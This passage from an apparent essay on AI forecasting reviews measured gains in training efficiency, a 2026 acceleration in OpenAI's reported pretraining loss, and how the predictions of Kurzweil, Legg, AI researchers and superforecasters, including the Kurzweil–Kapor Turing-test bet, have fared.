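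For a small model of fixed size, the team's total of under 100-fold over 11 years comes to at most about 1.5-fold a year. Patel and Han found a similar pace with a different method. They trained small models, using at most 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, with the best public design and text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two improvements were largely independent, so together they amount to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

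Patel and Han think research on designs was valuable mainly because it let researchers use larger amounts of computing. As networks grow, training tends to become unstable or run out of memory. They also warn that careful selection of text may help small models more than large ones. Their tests were fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice questions, so the exact ratio between data and design could be quite different for a leading model.

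Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that the effect exists but thinks it is small over short periods. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP one year and a better one with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP the next. The old methods would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to match the better model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. To find the gain without extra hardware, the company should use the new methods to train a model on the old budget of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to match that model, the gain is 2.5-fold.

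This is a sensible measure, and Davidson asks companies to publish such figures. His numbers are only illustrations, however, and a small yearly difference compounds: over ten years, 3.3-fold a year gives about 16 times as much progress as 2.5-fold.

### The fall in loss since early 2026

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onward, on a fixed sample of the company's own code (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most techniques in modern AI use intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, so progress in prediction is the best guide to progress in AI.

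Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fits two straight lines to the figures. Until February 2026 loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and after that by 0.156 a year, which is 7.1 times as fast. METR's range for the speedup is roughly 4 to 10 times, depending on the fit. Scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead, because each further cut in loss should take more computing than the last.

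There are reasons to doubt that the underlying pace of research rose sevenfold. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then solved the problem around March 2026, so two years of ordinary research took effect almost at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also reads the chart as showing little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later.

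The published loss fell from 0.904 for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, an average of 0.057 a year. That is about 2.6 times the earlier slope. By this rough check, a delay could explain much of the sevenfold change but probably not all of it.

Anthropic's record supports a smaller acceleration. The loss of its released models fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, or 0.020 a year. The loss of its unreleased models fell from 0.238 in August to 0.225 in November, or about 0.05 a year, which is about two and a half times as fast. This is weak evidence because it comes from only three unreleased models over three months.

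Measurement problems may have exaggerated the break in OpenAI's curve. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokens were longer and harder to predict, early progress would look slower than it was. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code was small, and Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Raschka would like to see the same values plotted against training compute. OpenAI left that out, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall came from hardware.

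The faster fall in loss has also not produced an equal acceleration in ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note of December 5 on why OpenAI's loss breaks its trend while Epoch AI's index and METR's own index do not. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. If so, a newer model can be much better at predicting text but only modestly ahead on tests where both models may reason at length.

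### Forecasts made from hardware alone

Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates assume that intelligence will always require the same amount of computing. When methods improve, that amount shrinks every year, and the date comes sooner than the falling price of computing alone implies.

Suppose a task takes a million times as much computing as someone can now afford, their budget never grows, and chips keep improving at their recent rate of 49% a year. The wait for the task to become affordable then depends heavily on how quickly methods improve.

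| Yearly gain from better methods | Basis | Years until the task is affordable |
|---|---|---|
| None | Hardware alone | 35 |
| 1.5-fold | Small models, Gundlach and colleagues | 17 |
| 1.9-fold | Small models, Patel and Han | 13 |
| 3-fold | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 9 |

Whether efficiency gains depend on scale changes the forecast in this example by up to eight years, more than most plausible disagreements about chip prices would. If the gains do depend on scale, a forecaster can't assume threefold progress without improving hardware, and the example's constant budget makes the larger figure harder to justify.

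Effective compute for the largest models grows 15-fold a year. On a log scale, better methods account for about 40% of that growth and cheaper chips for only about 15%. Growing budgets also contribute.

The amount of computing in a training run has become a poor guide to what the model can do. Our World in Data's highest estimate for any notable model is 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though half of the notable models have no estimate. That is about a third of what 10,000-fold growth since GPT-3 would imply. Anthropic disclosed in December that most Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that this figure includes reinforcement learning, and a reply there points out that the largest Claude models could still exceed it. If these numbers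 are right, companies near the frontier can differ by a factor of nine or more in the computing they use for a single model.

Kaplan attributes this to better methods, which he thinks have outpaced the growth in computing. He still regards computing as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need enormous amounts of it to run experiments, generate training data and do reinforcement learning. On this view, more hardware improves ability mainly by helping researchers, or AI systems working for them, find better methods faster. No scaling law describes how fast they will find them, and Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably bring a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

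## How the forecasts have fared

The deadline for Kurzweil's main forecast, human-level machines by 2029, is still three years away. But he has published dated predictions since the 1980s, and his 1999 book contains long lists of them for 2009, 2019 and 2029. Most concern devices and how people would use them, so they are only indirect evidence about machine intelligence, but people have checked the predictions for 2009 and 2019.

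### The predictions for 2009 and 2019

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) rated 115 of his 147 predictions for 2009 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. "Essentially correct" meant a few years late, which he thought fair because his lists were for decades rather than single years. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* cites an earlier count in which he rated 89 of 108 predictions as entirely correct.

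Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, asked volunteers to judge the predictions instead. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he divided the 2009 list into 172 statements, and nine people rated them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group rated them through Youtopia, a website where volunteers earned points. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019, and 34 people made 3,078 ratings.

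| Raters | Predictions | True or mostly true | Partly true or undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers, 2020 | 105 for 2019 | about 24% | about 10% | about 65% |

Kurzweil's twenty-year predictions were much less accurate than his ten-year ones. In 2020 the raters unanimously judged five statements false, all about virtual reality or simulated touch. They gave their highest rating to a prediction that the human underclass would still be an issue.

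Loose wording explains part of the gap between Kurzweil's score and the volunteers'. He predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" by 2009. He marked this correct because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and wore music players on their sleeves. Someone who pictured a computer sewn into a jacket would mark it false. He also counted cameras and music players as portable computers, which made his prediction that most portable computers would have no keyboard true.

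The results also depend on who judges the forecasts. The two groups of judges in 2013 differed by 12 points, though neither had a reputation at stake. Readers of *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested that raters may not know a product exists, and that Kurzweil may think a rare product is widespread.

The score also depends on what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions, and one rater marked the first false and the second true, for a score of 50%. If the passage were counted as one prediction about intelligent roads, it would score zero.

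Many of the predictions are linked because they depend on the same trend or invention, so a long list of them is less informative than it looks. If a forecaster has an even chance of being right on each of 100 independent predictions, luck typically moves the score by 5 percentage points. If the predictions instead fall into ten groups of ten, and all the predictions in a group succeed or fail together, luck typically moves the score by 16 points.

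Armstrong thought even 30% correct was much better than chance, since most specific statements about the future turn out false. That is plausible, but nobody has calculated the percentage expected by chance. Some predictions were also very safe. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong told the raters to ignore how trivial a statement was, so "People will breath oxygen" would count as true. Measuring Kurzweil's skill would have required asking other informed people in 1999 which of his statements they expected to come true.

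The pattern of hits and misses is more useful than the percentages. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed that Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did better on software. In 2019, nanotube circuits were still far from commercial use. But neural networks were widely used, and speech recognition and translation worked well enough for everyday conversation, which few people would have predicted from the methods of 1999.

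The forecasts were also weak on adoption. Falling prices can show when people could afford a technology, but not whether they will want to use it. Kurzweil expected most meetings and teaching to take place remotely by 2019. The technology was ready, but people preferred to meet in person until the 2020 pandemic.

Some of Ray Kurzweil's defenders think that what he predicts will happen, but later than he says. If his predictions are all ten years early, most of those for 2019 should be true by 2029. If change takes twice as long as he expected in 1999, they should be true by 2039, and the human-level machines he forecast for 2029 would arrive around 2059. Both ideas assume that his errors are uniform, but the difference between hardware and software suggests that they are not.

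### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

Kurzweil's bet with Kapor tests his forecast for 2029 more directly. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) puts the stake at $20,000, which will go to a charity of the winner's choice.

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules of the bet. In each trial, three judges exchange text messages with a computer and three people they don't know. Each judge questions each candidate for two hours, or 24 hours in all. The judges then rank the four candidates from least to most human. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank must equal or beat those of at least two of the people. A session consists of at least three trials, but the rules leave open how many the computer must pass. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029.

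Even a perfect imitator could fail the test because of the ranking. If the judges couldn't tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, the computer would quite often finish below two of the people.

Most published tests have been much shorter. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an earlier game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. Players identified their partner correctly 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when the partner was a language model.

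Jones and Bergen (2026) used a stricter design in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Each judge messaged a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which was the person. The table shows how often judges chose the AI system. The persona was a set of instructions to act like an introverted young person who used internet slang.

| System | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
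|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | – |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 17% |

The five-minute figures combine students and paid online workers, while only online workers took the longer test. Among online workers alone, Llama's score fell from 65% to 56% with the extra time, though a drop of that size could be due to chance. These results are not enough to predict what would happen in a two-hour test with judges picked by a committee. Jones and Bergen leave tests of an hour or more, and tests with expert judges, to future research.

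In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, 2025), judges had no time limit, and only one mistook the machine for a person. The experiment used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so it is better evidence that time helps judges than that current models would fail. Language models' success in the shorter tests doesn't seem to be limited to English, since *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that one passed a three-party test in Finnish.

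The test also measures something other than intelligence. Judges in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games asked about knowledge or reasoning only 12% of the time, and not knowing something was one of the best clues that a witness was human, so a machine can fail by knowing too much. Kapor could win because nobody taught a very capable system to act like an ordinary person for two hours.

The bet was still open in late 2026. Kurzweil has been careful about claiming victory. He dismissed the chatbot Eugene Goostman, whose promoters said in 2014 that it had passed the Turing test, and expected a long period of dubious claims. Barnett (2020), in *Longbets series by 2029 will a computer have passed the Turing test*, put the question to users of the forecasting site Metaculus. In October 2025 they gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

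### Shane Legg's date

Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has also long kept to one date. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a blog post from December 2009, he gave 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AI and 2028 as the mean of his forecast. He was 90% confident that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

Legg relied partly on hardware trends, but he explained better than Kurzweil why they mattered. He argued that more powerful computers let researchers search through more possible programs and succeed with a less efficient one. His argument did not depend on scanning a brain. But his hardware forecast was too optimistic. According to *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009), he expected computers capable of 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s to be commonplace by 2020. No supercomputer reached that speed on the standard test until 2022, and such machines are still rare.

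The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that Legg now defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI, which also covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later. In November 2026, Digg reported that Legg had raised his estimate for minimal AGI before 2028 to a provisional 65%.

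His old forecast accounts for only part of the 65%. In 2011 he described that forecast as a log-normal curve, which is a bell curve for the logarithm of the waiting time, with the same peak and average as before. If we count the wait from the end of 2011 and rule out every year through 2026, the curve gives only about a 14% chance that human-level AI arrives during 2027. The rest of the 65% must come from AI's recent achievements, from the lower standard of "minimal", or from both.

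Legg also predicted in 2011 that an impressive "proto-AGI" would appear within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of them learned, and would solve simple new problems. By the end of 2019, separate systems could do most of these things, but no single system combined them.

### Researchers and superforecasters

AI researchers have mostly expected human-level AI later than Kurzweil and Legg did. *Timeline of AI timelines* lists a survey from 2012–2013 in which experts gave a 50% chance of it by 2040. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares large surveys from 2022 and 2023. The median date for "high-level machine intelligence" was 13 years earlier in the second survey. In 2022, researchers expected AI to write simple Python programs in about 2027, but it could do so by 2023 or 2024.

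Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the following 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

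| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
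| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open math problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | about 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's. The largest error is the last one, which comes from a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 published AI researchers. Their forecast was nearly three decades too late for something that happened less than two years after the survey.

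"Almost everyone" is a little too strong. In the survey discussed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The median was far off only on Cybench, a security test, where it missed by 20 percentage points. Todd notes that forecasters also rightly expected no large effect on GDP or employment yet.

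In an earlier Metaculus tournament, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy. Kurzweil and Legg also expected too much from hardware. A forecaster can get the date about right despite expecting too much hardware if they also expect too little ability from each unit of it.

Many forecasters still give much later dates than Kurzweil. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed panels of experts and superforecasters since at least 2022, when it ran the tournament described in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023). In its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster gave 2047. These dates are for AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly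 non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century.

That standard is much higher than Legg's. If AI outperformed nearly all accountants, programmers and lawyers by 2030 but not therapists, Legg's forecast could be right even though the panel's standard had not been met. The difference in definitions probably explains much of the twenty-year gap. The panel's recent errors in forecasting benchmark scores a year or two ahead are a reason to think its dates are too late, but they don't show how far off forecasts for the last few occupations are.

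### What a near hit would prove

If human-level machines arrive in 2029, Kurzweil will deserve credit for a forecast he published thirty years earlier and never changed, but his argument could still be wrong.

Progress so far has come from training neural networks on text with silicon chips, not from the brain-scanning robots and nanotube circuits Kurzweil expected. Computing also got cheaper more slowly than he forecast, but for the largest models, bigger budgets and better training methods more than made up the difference. He didn't account for either when setting his dates. If his date for machine intelligence proves correct, it will be partly because his errors canceled out.

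Luck is another possible explanation. If someone picks a year at random from a century, the chance of landing within two years of the right one is 5%. With twenty such forecasters, the chance that at least one is that close is 64%. People have been predicting machine intelligence since the 1950s, and forecasters whose dates have passed get less attention. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines Kurzweil's 1999 book alongside the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organizers had hoped for a significant advance from one summer's work.

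The objection that we remember only the forecasters who turned out right is weaker against Kurzweil than against most, because he was the best-known forecaster in the field long before anyone could tell whether he was right. If a correct theory would put a forecaster within two years of the truth half the time, a forecast that accurate favors the theory over luck by ten to one. But the same is true of any theory that predicts the same date. Legg's idea that more computing makes the search for software easier also implied a date in the late 2020s, and it fits what happened better. So if Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 came true, that would be fairly good evidence that computing trends are informative, but no evidence for the brain-scanning route.

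Some critics suspect a more personal motive. In 2007 the writer Kevin Kelly proposed the "Maes–Garreau law", named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. It holds that people tend to predict that a technology they long for will arrive just in time for them to benefit. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948 and hopes that AI will help him avoid death, will be 81 in 2029, the year by which he expects human-level AI.

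His case fits the claim that forecasters predict AI will arrive just before they can expect to die, but a larger sample does not support it. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected 95 dated predictions of AI and found no such tendency. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away, and experts favored that range as much as other people did. This is a different bias, since a forecaster who always says "twenty years" never reaches the predicted date. Legg's 2009 forecast, 16 to 19 years ahead, was within the range. But he and Kurzweil kept their dates as the years passed, while people who only wanted to keep the date far off would have moved it back.

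### The case for following trends

Kurzweil may prove a better forecaster than most of the people who dismissed him, even though he was wrong about the mechanism. The date he gave in 1999 will be closer than the median answers in the surveys of 2012–2013, 2022 and 2023 if human-level AI arrives around 2030, but the 2023 median will be closer if it arrives around 2050.

Over shorter periods, forecasters who trusted trends have done well recently. Todd attributes his own errors to doubting a trend. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last. He often put his forecasts halfway between the old pace and the new one, but the new pace continued. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's coming success in mathematics, a forecast the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".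 *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that many readers thought extreme, also did well, with events moving 70 to 90% as fast as it had described.

A trend can be a good guide even when nobody understands it. Sailors used tide tables long before Newton explained the tides. In AI, a steady rise in computing, money and researchers gave people more chances to find a method that worked, so a forecaster didn't have to know which method it would be.

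This defense has limits. Progress was unusually fast during Todd's 18 months, so anyone who predicted fast progress would have looked good. The same confidence in trends led Kurzweil to expect convincing virtual reality by 2019, and the chip industry to expect clock speeds it never reached. A forecaster who is wrong about what drives a trend also can't tell which changes should make them abandon it.

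The recent successful forecasts also came mostly from extrapolating trends in what AI can do, such as benchmark scores and the length of tasks it can complete. Kurzweil had no such measures in 1999, when the price of computing was one of the few relevant quantities with a long record. Forecasters in 2026 can track AI's abilities directly, so they have less need to infer them from the price of computing.
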